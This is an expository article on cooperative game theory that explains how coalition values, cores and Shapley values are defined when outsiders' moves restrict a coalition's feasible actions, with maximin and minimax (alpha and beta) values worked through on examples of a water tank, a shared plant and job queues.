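# Assigning values to coalitions when outsiders' actions change what a coalition can do: maximin, minimax and leader-follower definitions

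## What a coalition's value is, and why outsiders complicate it

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements. Its central problem is how such players might divide what they gain by working together. Its basic tool is a list of the payoffs that each group of players could obtain on its own. Researchers have used such lists to divide the cost of a runway among the aircraft that land on it, a machine's time among jobs, and a river's water among countries.

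Listing what each group could obtain on its own is easy when groups do not affect one another, but they often do. One group's job may occupy a machine that another group needs, or one country may take water that would otherwise reach the next. What a group could obtain then depends on what everyone else does, so "on its own" has no definite meaning until we specify the others' actions.

### Players, coalitions and values

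Suppose three growers share a tank holding four units of water. The first unit on grower 1's field adds 5 to the value of the crop (in thousands of euros, say), and the second adds 3. The figures are 4 and 2 for grower 2, and 3 and 1 for grower 3. A third unit on any field adds nothing. If all three cooperate, they can add the most value by giving two units to grower 1 and one to each of the others, for a total of 5 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 15.

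The growers are the players, and N is the set of all of them. A coalition S is any non-empty group of players, so three players can form seven coalitions and ten can form 1,023. N is the grand coalition, and the outsiders, written N\S, are the players not in S. The value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), the total payoff its members can obtain without the outsiders' cooperation. Here v(N) = 15.

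A single number per coalition is enough only if the members can split their total in any way they like. Serrano's survey *Cooperative Games* (2007) ties this condition to money that moves payoff between players one for one, which is called transferable utility. The growers can pay each other, so they meet the condition. Where players cannot compensate each other, the theory needs a set of possible payoff combinations for each coalition.

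Suppose for now that a grower alone can get 0, growers 1 and 2 together can get 9, growers 1 and 3 can get 8, and growers 2 and 3 can get 7.

### What the values are for

These numbers can be used to test whether a division of the 15 is stable. A coalition has a reason to leave if it could earn more by itself than the division pays it. The core is the set of divisions in which the payments add up to v(N) and every coalition S receives at least v(S), so no coalition has a reason to leave. Paying the growers 6, 5 and 4 is in the core because 6 + 5 ≥ 9, 6 + 4 ≥ 8 and 5 + 4 ≥ 7. Paying them 9, 3 and 3 is not, because growers 2 and 3 would together receive 6 but could make 7 by themselves.

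Some games have no stable division. In Serrano's example, three players vote on who gets one unit of money, and any two of them form a majority. A stable division must therefore give each pair at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967) proved a general test in which players divide their time among coalitions, with each player's fractions adding up to one. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable yields more than v(N). In the voting game, if each player spends half their time in each of their two pairs, the timetable yields 1.5, which is more than v(N) = 1. For the growers, the same timetable yields (9 + 8 + 7)/2 = 12, which is less than 15.

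The other use is to compute a fair division. The Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953, pays each player the average of what that player adds on arrival, over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Grower 1 comes first in two of the six orders and adds nothing, adds 9 when joining grower 2, adds 8 when joining grower 3, and adds 15 − 7 = 8 in each of the two orders that end with grower 1. The average is (0 + 0 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 8)/6 = 5.5. Growers 2 and 3 get 5 and 4.5. With n players the formula for player i is

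Shᵢ(v) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i (the empty group included, with value 0), and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley's argument for it was axiomatic. It is the only rule that pays out the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, pays the sum of the two separate payments.

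Serrano interprets the core as a prediction of what freely forming groups would settle on and the Shapley value as a recommendation. The Shapley value can lie outside the core. In the voting game, it gives each player a third, but any two players can do better by leaving. For the growers, it lies in the core.

### Values of situations that never happen

The value of 9 for growers 1 and 2 assumes that grower 3 had already drawn two units, so the pair put the remaining two where they added 5 and 4. If growers 1 and 2 had reached the tank while it was full, they would have drawn all four units and made 5 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 14. Every coalition smaller than N has two such values, one for drawing after the outsiders and one for drawing before them.

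| Coalition | Value if the outsiders draw first | Value if the coalition draws first |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 8 |
| {2} | 0 | 6 |
| {3} | 0 | 4 |
| {1, 2} | 9 | 14 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 12 |
| {2, 3} | 7 | 10 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 15 | 15 |

With the right-hand column the core is empty, because the growers could individually demand 8, 6 and 4, a total of 18, and there is only 15 to share. The Shapley value becomes 7, 5 and 3, so a third of grower 3's earlier payment goes to grower 1. The tank, the fields and the joint plan are unchanged. The only difference is in the assumption about what would happen if the growers fell out, which does not happen when they cooperate.

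So every value except v(N) describes an event that the agreement prevents. Nobody can observe that event, and whoever sets up the game has to say what the outsiders would do in it. Serrano points out that the standard formulation contains an unstated assumption that outsiders cannot stop S from reaching its payoffs. That is reasonable for people who trade goods they already own, but wrong for the tank.

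One response is to record a separate value for S under every way in which the outsiders might group themselves. This is called a game in partition function form. For ten players it takes 562,595 numbers instead of 1,023, and each number still depends on an assumption about how the outsiders behave once they have grouped. Atay and Trudeau (2026), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, give this burden as the reason researchers studying queues, networks and rivers have settled for a simpler approach, in which the coalition moves either before everybody else or after them.

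### Changing what an action pays, and changing which actions exist

*A Sequential Approach to the Characteristic Function and the Core in Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2001) deals with problems, such as cartels, trade agreements and pollution treaties, in which outsiders usually don't change which actions a coalition can take but do change the payoff from each action. This effect on payoffs is a direct externality. For example, a firm can charge any price, but its profit from charging 10 depends on whether its rival charges 9 or 12.

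In the model that Atay and Trudeau study, a player's payoff depends only on that player's own action, but outsiders affect which actions are available. This is a feasibility externality. In the tank example, a first unit of water on grower 1's field adds 5 no matter who else is watering, provided a unit is left. In a queue for a machine that handles one job per period, no other job can use the first period once it is taken, but the cost of being served third does not change. On a river shared by several countries, water consumed upstream is no longer available downstream, but each litre that does arrive is worth as much as before. Outsiders can also add options. Once a neighbour has run a line to the power station, a household may connect through the neighbour instead of building a longer line of its own.

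A coalition that moves first needs to forecast the outsiders' reply under a direct externality, but not under a pure feasibility externality. Growers 1 and 2, having drawn their four units, keep the 14 whatever grower 3 does next, whereas a rival can still undercut a firm that has fixed its price. Direct externalities also create an accounting problem, which Atay and Trudeau raise in their conclusion. When one group's action changes another group's payoff, someone has to decide which group gets the credit.

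Whether an externality is direct or a feasibility externality depends partly on how the modeller writes down the actions. Suppose several buyers share a plant whose cost per unit rises with output. When outsiders buy more, the coalition's own units become more expensive, which looks like a direct externality. Atay and Trudeau instead make payment part of the action, so a buyer chooses both a quantity and which units' costs to cover. If the outsiders have bought first and covered only the cheapest units, the coalition has to cover more expensive ones. This is now a feasibility externality, so all their results on feasibility externalities apply.

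### From opponents to alpha and beta

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by treating the outsiders as opponents. *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate* (Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2003) describes v(S) under von Neumann and Morgenstern's method as the value of a two-sided contest in which S tries to maximise its total payoff and N\S tries to minimise it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, such a contest has one definite value when both sides may randomise, so it makes no difference which side commits first.

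Currarini and Marini partly defend the idea. They write that the hostile outsiders are a device for finding the least that S could end up with, not a forecast. But they object that it has the outsiders punish a departing coalition too heavily and harm themselves unreasonably in doing so. For example, grower 3 could leave growers 1 and 2 with nothing by emptying all four units on the ground, but would lose its own crop.

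Francis Edgeworth described the core for markets in 1881, and it entered game theory through Donald Gillies's work in the 1950s. In 1959 Robert Aumann extended it to games in general through the notion of an acceptable point. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates the definition, under which a combination of strategies is acceptable if, for every coalition, the outsiders can prevent its members from all obtaining more. Peters and Sudhölter (2012), in *Bezalel Peleg*, their review of Peleg's work, credit the explicit formulation of both "alpha" and "beta" values to Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, though histories of the subject often date the split between the two to Aumann's 1959 paper.

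*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) gives the clearest early statement of the alpha and beta definitions. Alpha concerns what S can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do, and beta concerns what the outsiders cannot prevent S from getting when S can adapt its action to theirs. Aumann noted that the difference is between a maximin and a minimax, and that it disappears in two-player games. It therefore also disappears for transferable payoffs if both sides can randomise, because S and N\S then act like two players, one trying to raise S's total payoff and the other trying to lower it. But the minimax theorem requires each side to have a fixed set of actions. Under a feasibility externality, that set depends on who has already moved, so the order of moves matters again.

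Atay and Trudeau cite pages 136–138 of Martin Shubik's *Game Theory in the Social Sciences* (1982) for the textbook version. They assign the two Greek letters to the opposite orders of play from Aumann's, so checking who moves first is safer than relying on the letter.

### What has to be settled before computing anything

The facts of the case often determine who moves first. Currarini and Marini contrast two examples. In one, countries publicly leave the negotiating table, and then everyone chooses at the same time. In the other, a firm breaks a cartel by cutting its price. The other firms learn of the break from the new price and can only react, so the defector moves first.

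A coalition's value also depends on what the outsiders want. When growers 1 and 2 move second, their value is 9 if grower 3 waters a field and 0 if grower 3 tries to ruin them. Atay and Trudeau consider only outsiders who do the best they can for themselves, and regard values based on pure spite as too low to be of interest. Those values may still be useful to a coalition that wants to know its guaranteed minimum.

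When there are several outsiders, a coalition's value also depends on whether they act together. If one country abandons a pollution treaty, the remaining members may keep the treaty among themselves or may each return to pursuing their own interests, and the departing country will usually fare differently in the two cases. Institutional rules can also determine whether outsiders act together. Currarini and Marini mention environmental agreements whose rules allow at most one coalition to form, which is a good reason to treat everyone outside it as acting alone.

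## Describing how outsiders change a coalition's feasible actions

Before deciding how the outsiders would behave, a modeller needs to describe how each of their possible moves would change the coalition's options. Atay and Trudeau's model does this with action sets, an inactive option, feasible sets and revenues.

### The parts of the model

Each player i has a set of actions, A_i, which includes an inactive option, ⊖. A grower can draw 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units from the tank, and ⊖ means drawing 0. A plan for a coalition is one action for each member.

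The feasible set f_S(a) contains the plans open to coalition S after the outsiders have carried out plan a. If grower 3 has drawn two units, growers 1 and 2 can draw at most two between them, which leaves six plans: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If grower 3 is inactive, they can draw up to four units and have 15 plans. The set f_N contains the plans open to everyone together, which here are all combinations of three draws that total four units or less.

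Each player's revenue, R_i, depends only on that player's own action, so the model has no direct externalities. A coalition's revenue is the sum of its members' revenues, and v(N) is the largest total revenue that any plan in f_N yields.

### Feasibility complementarity

Atay and Trudeau impose one condition on these sets. A plan b is feasible for S after the outsiders' plan a exactly when the two plans together are feasible for everyone:

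b ∈ f_S(a) if and only if (b, a) ∈ f_N.

Under this condition, the order of moves determines who gets to choose but not which combinations are possible, and a modeller needs to write down only f_N. The set f_S(a) consists of S's part of every combination in f_N in which the outsiders' part is a. Feasible sets derived this way satisfy the condition automatically, but separate rules for each side may violate it.

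Atay and Trudeau illustrate the danger with an example in which S and the outsiders each have 10 euros to spend. Every euro the outsiders spend reduces S's budget by one euro, but S's spending does not affect theirs. If S goes first, it can spend 10, and the outsiders can then spend 10 as well. If the outsiders go first and spend 10, S has nothing left. The combination (10, 10) is therefore possible only if S goes first, so no choice of f_N is consistent with both orders.

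This affects the coalitions' values. If the grand coalition has to respect the deduction from S's budget, it can spend at most 10 in total. But if S moves first and the outsiders move last, they spend 20 between them, so the two groups would seem able to spend more separately than together. The modeller can remove this conflict by making the date part of the action. Then f_N can include "S spends 10 in January and the outsiders spend 10 in February" and exclude the reverse order.

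Atay and Trudeau also require that a feasible set is never empty, on the grounds that a coalition can always stay inactive. This requirement can apply only to plans that the outsiders could carry out while S is inactive. Suppose growers 2 and 3 each plan to draw four units from a tank that holds only four. If grower 1 could stay inactive given those plans, complementarity would put (0, 4, 4) into f_N, even though the tank cannot supply eight units. For any plan a that the outsiders can carry out while S is inactive, the requirement needs no separate assumption, because (⊖, a) is in f_N and complementarity then puts ⊖ in f_S(a).

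### Testing the sign

The sign test compares what a coalition S can do after the outsiders have acted with what it can do while they are inactive. The externality is negative if, for every S and every plan a that its outsiders could carry out while S is inactive, all the plans in f_S(a) are also in f_S(⊖). It is positive if, for every such S and a, all the plans in f_S(⊖) are also in f_S(a). The tank has a negative externality because drawing water never gives anyone else a new option.

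Atay and Trudeau apply their model to five problems that operations researchers have studied for decades. In a claims problem, several people have claims on an estate that is too small to pay them all. In a spanning tree problem, players need a connection to a source, such as a power station, and want the cheapest network that connects everyone.

| Problem | A player's action | Constraint | Sign |
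|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for one machine | The period in which the player's job runs | No two jobs run in the same period | Negative |
| River | The amount of water the player consumes | At every point, consumption there and upstream is no more than the inflow there and upstream | Negative |
| Claims on an estate | The amount the player takes, up to the claim | The total taken is no more than the estate | Negative |
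| Spanning tree | The link the player builds, to the source or to another player | Each active player's links lead to the source through active players | Positive |
| Runway | The stretch of runway the player builds | Each active player has a complete strip of the length it needs | Positive |

The externality is positive only if every plan in f_S(⊖) is also in f_S(a). For example, after outsiders have built the first kilometre of a runway, S could still build a kilometre of its own, so f_S(a) has to include that plan even though it is wasteful. If a modeller leaves out wasteful plans, f_S(a) and f_S(⊖) will each contain plans that the other lacks, and the modeller may wrongly conclude that the externality has no definite sign.

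Problems of the same type can have different signs. Atay and Trudeau also describe a queue in which the players buy as many machines of their own as they like. A coalition that joins others can use the empty slots on their machines as well as buy its own, so the sign is positive. The shared plant has a negative sign when unit costs rise, but a positive sign when each extra unit costs less than the one before, because earlier buyers then pay for the expensive units.

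### When the sign is mixed

Suppose the plant's first unit costs 5, the second 2 and the third 6. If everyone else is inactive, a buyer pays 5 for one unit or 7 for two. If an outsider has already bought one unit for 5, the buyer pays 2 for one unit or 8 for two. The outsider's purchase makes one unit cheaper and two units more expensive, so neither feasible set contains the other.

Going first is then better for some buyers and worse for others, even when they face the same plant and the same outsider. A buyer who wants one unit, worth 6 to them, gains 1 by going before the outsider and 4 by going after. A buyer who wants two units, worth 8 and 6 to them, gains 7 by going before and 6 by going after.

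The modeller can start by checking whether the sign is really mixed for the coalition S being studied. The formal definition covers every coalition and every plan that outsiders might carry out, but to rank going first against going last for S, it is enough to compare f_S(⊖) with f_S(a) at the plans a that its outsiders would actually choose.

If the sign is mixed even there, the modeller can use a wider search that Atay and Trudeau define in their 2024 preprint. Some members of S move first, anticipating how their choices will affect everyone after them. The outsiders then jointly do what is best for themselves, and the remaining members of S move last. The modeller repeats this for every way of splitting S into early and late movers, and uses the highest and lowest totals as the limits on what S can expect. A coalition of three has eight such splits, including everyone first and everyone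 last. A single buyer has only two, which give limits of 1 and 4 for the buyer who wants one unit, and 6 and 7 for the buyer who wants two.

These definitions work whatever the sign of the externality, but a single sign can simplify the calculation. Under a negative externality, going first always gives the highest total and going last the lowest, so the modeller can skip the other splits. Under a positive externality, going first gives the lowest total, but a split sometimes gives a higher total than going last.

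### Older models with the same feature

Economists studied choices that restrict other people's choices long before operations researchers needed to value coalitions. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, Debreu (1952) described a society in which the actions available to each agent depend on what everyone else does. The agents' actions together determine the outcome, and each agent has preferences over outcomes. In equilibrium, each agent's action is allowed given the others' actions, and no agent would gain by switching to another allowed action. Nash's equilibrium is the special case in which others' actions do not restrict anyone's choice.

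The best-known application is to markets, where what a buyer can afford depends on prices. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) used such a system, which they called an abstract economy, to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

Debreu's agents act alone, but Ichiishi (1981), in *A Social Coalitional Equilibrium Existence Lemma*, let them form coalitions whose members cooperate while outsiders still influence them. He described the result as a synthesis of Nash equilibrium and the core. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2004), in *Payoffs-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, restate the model formally. An equilibrium divides the players into coalitions and assigns each player a strategy. Each coalition's strategies must be feasible given everyone's strategies, and no group may have a feasible alternative that all its members prefer when outsiders'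 strategies are held fixed.

| Model | Who chooses | What the feasible set depends on | What a player's payoff depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debreu | Individuals | The other agents' actions | Everyone's actions |
| Ichiishi | Coalitions | Everyone's current strategies, including the coalition's own | Everyone's current strategies, the coalition's new plan, and which coalition the player is in |
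| Atay and Trudeau | Coalitions | The outsiders' actions | The player's own action |

Both older models therefore allow direct externalities as well as feasibility externalities. They are more general than Atay and Trudeau's model but serve a different purpose, as the tank example shows. Suppose no grower draws more than two units, since a third would be useless. Debreu's equilibria are then all the ways of emptying the tank: (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2), (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). In each, nobody can draw another unit and nobody wants to draw less. Grower 1 makes 0, 5 or 8 depending on the equilibrium, and the definition does not determine which of these is the value of {1}.

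Letting coalitions change their draws together shortens the list. At (1, 2, 1), growers 1 and 2 could switch to draws of 2 and 1, which would raise their combined revenue from 11 to 12, and a payment from grower 1 to grower 2 could leave both better off. If strategies can include payments, only the draws (2, 1, 1) remain, and no one makes a payment, because anyone paying could keep the same draw and stop paying. The growers therefore receive 8, 4 and 3. This divides the total of 15 among the growers but does not give a value for each coalition. It also assumes that outsiders keep drawing the same amounts when a group breaks away.

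The existence theorems also require more of the action sets. Bonnisseau and Iehlé's list of conditions for Ichiishi's equilibrium includes convex strategy sets, which means that any mixture of two strategies is also a strategy. Water satisfies this if growers can draw fractions of a unit. Queue slots and network links do not. For example, a job cannot run in a mixture of the first and third periods. Atay and Trudeau need only assume that each coalition's maximisation problem has a solution.

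Urai, Shiozawa and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalization of the Social Coalitional Equilibrium Structure*, extend Ichiishi's model, which puts each agent in exactly one coalition, so that agents can belong to several firms at once. Their version has one constraint for what a coalition can do within the existing arrangement and another for what it can do if it breaks away. This distinction is useful in any of these models. The two constraints can differ a lot, since a household connected through its neighbour's power line, for example, may lose that connection if it leaves the agreement. The constraint on breaking away is the one that matters for v(S).

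### Modelling errors and how they show

Because every job in a queue has to run eventually, a modeller can easily leave inactivity out of the action sets. Then f_S(⊖) does not exist, and the sign test cannot be applied because it compares f_S(a) with f_S(⊖). Atay and Trudeau let a player leave a job unprocessed, at a cost so high that no one would choose to. If the cost is too low, coalitions will leave work undone. For example, if a job has a waiting cost of 10 per period, running it third costs 30, so a penalty of 25 would make it cheaper never to run the job than to run it third.

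If an optimisation program reports that a coalition's feasible set is empty, the modeller should find the cause before entering a value of 0. One cause is evaluating f_S at a plan that the outsiders could not carry out, like the two growers drawing four units each. Another is writing a need as a constraint. If a town must have three units of river water and its upstream neighbours have taken everything, no plan satisfies the constraint. The town will still do something, so the model should let it go short at a stated cost. The modeller has to estimate that cost, and it may be the most important number in the problem. Ichiishi's existence result also requires every coalition's feasible set to be non-empty.

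**Mistaking a direct effect for a constraint.** Rewriting a cost increase as a constraint works for the shared plant because buyers who have paid for the cheap units keep that price whatever later buyers do. If the plant instead charges everyone the average cost, later purchases raise the bills of people who have already bought. A modeller who treats an early buyer's low bill as part of a feasible plan will then find that complementarity forbids later purchases that would raise it, which gives the early buyer a veto that does not exist in reality. The modeller can detect this error by taking a combination that the model forbids and asking whether the second mover could still carry out its part. If it could, and the only consequence is that the first mover is worse off, the effect is direct.

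Ignoring a direct effect can also make the sign test misleading. In Atay and Trudeau's preprint, four jobs share a machine that an employee recalibrates once every two periods. Two jobs that share a calibration reduce each other's quality by an amount that depends on the pair. If a coalition has to pay for the damage it causes, players 1 and 2 get −14 by taking the last two slots, but −18 if player 1 goes first and player 2 goes last. Going last together is better even though the competition for slots is a negative externality, which should make going last the worst position. Once player 1 has taken the first slot, the outsiders do best by taking slots that leave player 2 sharing a calibration with player 4, the most damaging match.

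If two growers each announce that they will draw four units, f_N rules out both doing so but does not determine who gets the water. Bonnisseau and Iehlé's restatement of Ichiishi's model defines payoffs only for feasible plans, so it gives none for this clash. Atay and Trudeau let whoever moves first keep their plan. The usual sign that a model lacks a rule for whose plan gives way is that a coalition and its outsiders both have values that assume they went first. For growers 1 and 2 and for grower 3, these values are 14 and 4, which add up to 18 when only 15 is available. Each can serve as an upper limit, but the two cannot occur together.

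A first-mover rule can also give a player a right that its location does not. Suppose ten units of water enter a river in the upstream country and none enter downstream. If the downstream country moves first and claims all ten, the upstream country's feasible set contains only zero consumption. In practice, the upstream country could take the water as it flowed past. Moving first therefore has to mean holding a claim that the others respect, and a modeller who does not believe in such a claim should not use a value that depends on it.

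## Maximin and minimax values: outsiders who try to hurt the coalition

Aumann's alpha and beta values both assume that the outsiders act together and want S to earn as little as possible. They differ only in who commits first. When nobody's choice restricts anybody else's, committing first is never an advantage, so alpha is at most beta. When choices do restrict each other (a feasibility externality), committing first can be a large advantage, and alpha can exceed beta.

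### Committing first and replying

In the classical setting, S picks a plan a from a fixed set, the outsiders pick a plan b from another fixed set, and u_S(a, b) is the total payoff of S's members. The two values are

alpha: v_α(S) = max_a min_b u_S(a, b),

beta: v_β(S) = min_b max_a u_S(a, b).

*A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) explains both formulas as sequences of moves. Under alpha, S commits to a plan and the outsiders choose the reply that leaves S with the least. Under beta, the outsiders commit to a plan and S chooses its best reply. This matches Aumann's contrast between what S can guarantee itself and what the outsiders cannot prevent it from getting.

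Suppose S is a pair of firms that can sell either in the city or on the coast, and a rival can run a price promotion in one of the two places. The pair's total profit is:

| | Rival promotes in the city | Rival promotes on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| S sells in the city | 1 | 4 |
| S sells on the coast | 3 | 2 |

If S commits first, the rival promotes wherever S has gone, so S gets 1 in the city or 2 on the coast. S therefore chooses the coast, and alpha is 2. If the rival commits first, S goes to the other place and gets 3 or 4. The rival chooses the place that leaves S with 3, so beta is 3.

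To see why alpha is never more than beta here, take any plan a for S and any plan b for the outsiders. The outsiders' most harmful reply to a leaves S with at most u_S(a, b), and S's best reply to b gives it at least u_S(a, b):

min over b′ of u_S(a, b′) ≤ u_S(a, b) ≤ max over a′ of u_S(a′, b).

The left end depends only on a and the right end only on b. The inequality between them holds for every pair of plans, so it holds when a makes the left end largest, which gives alpha, and b makes the right end smallest, which gives beta.

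The values are equal when neither side gains from knowing the other's plan. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives conditions for this. Both sides must choose from convex sets, and the payoff must be concave in the maximising side's choice and convex in the minimising side's. Any game with finitely many plans meets these conditions once both sides can randomise, because the expected payoff is linear in each side's probabilities. If S goes to the city a quarter of the time, it expects 2.5 wherever the rival promotes. If the rival tosses a fair coin to decide where to promote, S expects 2.5 wherever it goes. With randomisation, alpha and beta are therefore both 2.5. The side that moves second knows the other side's probabilities but not the result of the draw.

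Members of the same side must also be able to randomise together to guarantee that alpha and beta are equal. Suppose player 1 faces two outsiders, all three choose heads or tails, and player 1 loses 1 if all three choices match. If player 1 commits first, the outsiders both pick the side that player 1 is more likely to choose, so player 1 expects to lose at least 1/2. If the outsiders commit first but must randomise separately, player 1 always has a reply with an expected loss of at most 1/4. Alpha is therefore −1/2 and beta is −1/4. If the outsiders can randomise together, beta also falls to −1/2.

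Randomising is not enough to make the two values agree when players cannot transfer payoff. In an example from Aumann, players 1 and 2 together choose a row, and player 3 chooses a column. If both sides choose their first option, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1. If both choose their second, these payoffs are swapped. Otherwise players 1 and 2 each get 0. Their total is always 0, so alpha and beta are both 0 if they can compensate each other. If they cannot, they may want to ensure that neither expects a loss. When player 3 plays the first column with probability q, they can do this by playing the first row with probability 1 − q. No single probability works for every q, so they cannot do it if they have to commit first.

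Aumann thought beta might prove to be the more significant concept because, when the same game is played infinitely often, a coalition that breaks an agreement can adapt to its punishment. He showed that the payoffs in the beta-core are exactly those of the repeated game's strong equilibria, in which no coalition can gain in the long run by changing its members' strategies.

### Scarf's theorem

Without transferable payoffs, the alpha-core consists of the joint plans for which no coalition has an alternative that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. Herbert Scarf proved in 1971 that this set is non-empty under fairly mild conditions. As restated by Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025) in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, the conditions are that there are finitely many players, each player's strategy set is convex and compact, and each player's payoff is continuous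 and quasi-concave in everyone's strategies. Quasi-concavity means that the average of two joint plans is never worse for a player than the worse of the two. *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) obtains the same result as a corollary of a theorem about general preferences.

The proof works by averaging plans. Suppose players divide their time among coalitions, as in the Bondareva–Shapley test, and each coalition S has a plan that guarantees every member i a payoff of at least xᵢ. Each player then uses the average of their parts in these plans, weighted by the time they give each coalition.

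From player i's point of view, this average is also an average over the coalitions S that include i, where each outsider j plays an average of what j does in the coalitions that include j but not i. S's plan guarantees i at least xᵢ whatever the outsiders do, so by quasi-concavity i also gets at least xᵢ from the averaged plan. All the players together can therefore achieve whatever the separate coalitions could guarantee. Scarf had shown in 1967 that this is enough for a non-empty core.

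The argument fails for beta because the outsiders' averaged behaviour differs from one member of S to the next, so S's plan has to work against several of the outsiders' plans at once. A plan that works against all of their plans meets this requirement, but a reply to one particular plan may not.

Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis note that Scarf found examples with empty beta-cores, and that such examples are easy to construct. For example, suppose each of three neighbours can order a payment of up to 1 between the other two, and can also give either of them up to 2 of their own money. The payoffs are linear, so Scarf's theorem applies.

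**Alpha.** The outcome in which nobody pays anything is in the alpha-core. Neighbours 1 and 2 could each order neighbour 3 to pay 1 to the other. But they have to fix these gifts in advance, so neighbour 3 could then order one of them to pay 1 to the other, and at least one of them would end up with 0 or less. A single neighbour cannot guarantee a gain, and all three cannot gain together because the payoffs always add up to 0.

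No outcome is in the beta-core. Any neighbour who gets less than −2 can do better by refusing to make gifts, since the other two can take at most 1 each. If nobody gets less than −2, the worst-off neighbour gets at most 0 and the middle one at most 1. These two can order the best-off neighbour to pay each of them 1. After seeing what the best-off neighbour has ordered, they can use gifts to reach 1.5 for the middle neighbour and 0.5 for the worst-off, so both gain.

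Scarf's theorem does not extend to transferable payoffs either. If the neighbours could pay each other after seeing all the orders, each pair would have a value of 2 whether it moved first or second. The grand coalition would have a value of 0, so the alpha-core and the beta-core would both be empty.

### When one side's choice restricts the other's

The classical formulas let hostile outsiders choose anything in their strategy sets, including choices they could not carry out together. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis give an example in which three people each own one unit of a good. Each person's payoff is their own consumption minus the larger of the other two people's consumption levels. A person who acts alone can consume 1 unit. If the outsiders can consume up to 3 units each, as the strategy sets allow, that person's guaranteed payoff is 1 − 3 = −2. If the outsiders can consume only the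 2 units they own, the guaranteed payoff is 1 − 2 = −1.

Whether impossible replies count affects the core. Suppose the three agree to consume 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which gives the first person −1.5. The first person has no reason to leave if impossible replies count, but if only feasible replies count, leaving guarantees −1, so the agreement is unstable. Nicholas Yannelis argued in 1991 for counting only feasible replies. This makes it easier for coalitions to object, and Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis cite a three-person exchange economy, found by Holly in 1994, in which the resulting core is empty.

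Under a feasibility externality, unlike in that example, what the outsiders can do depends on what S has done. Suppose a plant has 10 units of capacity, S can use up to 7, the outsiders can use up to 8, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever uses it. If S commits first, it uses 7 units and nothing the outsiders do can reduce its payoff, so alpha is 7. If the outsiders commit first, they hurt S most by using 8 units, which leaves 2 for S, so beta is 2.

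The earlier proof does not apply because it requires a payoff u_S(a, b) for every pair of plans. No payoff is defined when S uses 7 units and the outsiders use 8, since together they would need 15.

With R_S(a) for S's total revenue from plan a, and ⊖ for inactivity as before, the formulas become

v_α(S) = max over a in f_S(⊖) of min over b in f_{N\S}(a) of R_S(a),

v_β(S) = min over b in f_{N\S}(⊖) of max over a in f_S(b) of R_S(a).

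In the alpha formula, the minimum has no effect because S's revenue does not depend on b. Alpha is therefore S's first-mover value, the most it can earn by choosing while the outsiders are inactive. In the beta formula, the outsiders can stay inactive, which gives S the same options as when it moves first. Since the outsiders pick whatever is worst for S, beta cannot be more than alpha. So in a model with only feasibility externalities, the classical inequality is reversed or the two values are equal.

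The maximin and minimax values are equal if the externality is positive, because outsiders then do the most harm by doing nothing. Suppose an airline needs a strip that costs 10 to build. If the airline goes first, it pays 10. If hostile outsiders go first, they build nothing, and the airline still pays 10.

In *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, Goktas and Greenwald (2021) found the same reversal in a problem where the players' choices also affect payoffs directly. One player chooses x to minimise x² + y + 1 and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both x and y between −1 and 1. If the players can choose independently, the result is 2 whoever moves first, as the minimax theorem predicts.

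Goktas and Greenwald add the constraint x + y ≤ 0. If the maximiser goes first and chooses y = 1, the minimiser must choose x = −1, and the payoff is 3. If the minimiser goes first and chooses x = 1/2, the maximiser can choose at most y = −1/2, and the payoff is 3/4. The action sets are still convex and the payoff function has not changed, so the constraint alone causes the difference. Goktas and Greenwald conclude that such a problem is better understood as a leader-follower game than as a simultaneous-move game.

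### Who gives way when plans clash

The reversal depends on the rule that when two plans clash, the side that moved second must change its plan. In the plant example, suppose both sides announce plans before either acts, and S announces 7 while the outsiders announce 8. If S announced first, the outsiders have to change their plan, and S gets 7. If the outsiders announced first, S has to change its plan. The same pair of announcements is therefore worth different amounts to S in the two orders, so alpha and beta no longer use the same payoff function. The classical proof does not apply because it compares a maximin and a minimax of one function.

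Suppose instead that whenever the two plans clash, S's plan is void and S gets 0, whoever announced first. Every pair of plans then has one payoff, and each side can announce anything it could do if the other were inactive, so the classical proof that alpha is at most beta works again. In the plant example, S can be sure of carrying out only plans that use 2 units or fewer, so alpha falls to 2, the same as beta.

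The maximin and minimax values can still differ. Suppose S and the outsiders each have one job to run, there are two equally good time slots, and S's job always gives way if both choose the same slot. Running S's job is worth 1 to S. If S has to commit to a slot first, the outsiders choose the same one and S gets 0, its maximin value. If S sees the outsiders' choice first, it takes the other slot and gets 1, its minimax value.

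| Who gives way in a clash | Plant: alpha | Plant: beta | Slots: alpha | Slots: beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever moves second | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always S | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the outsiders | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

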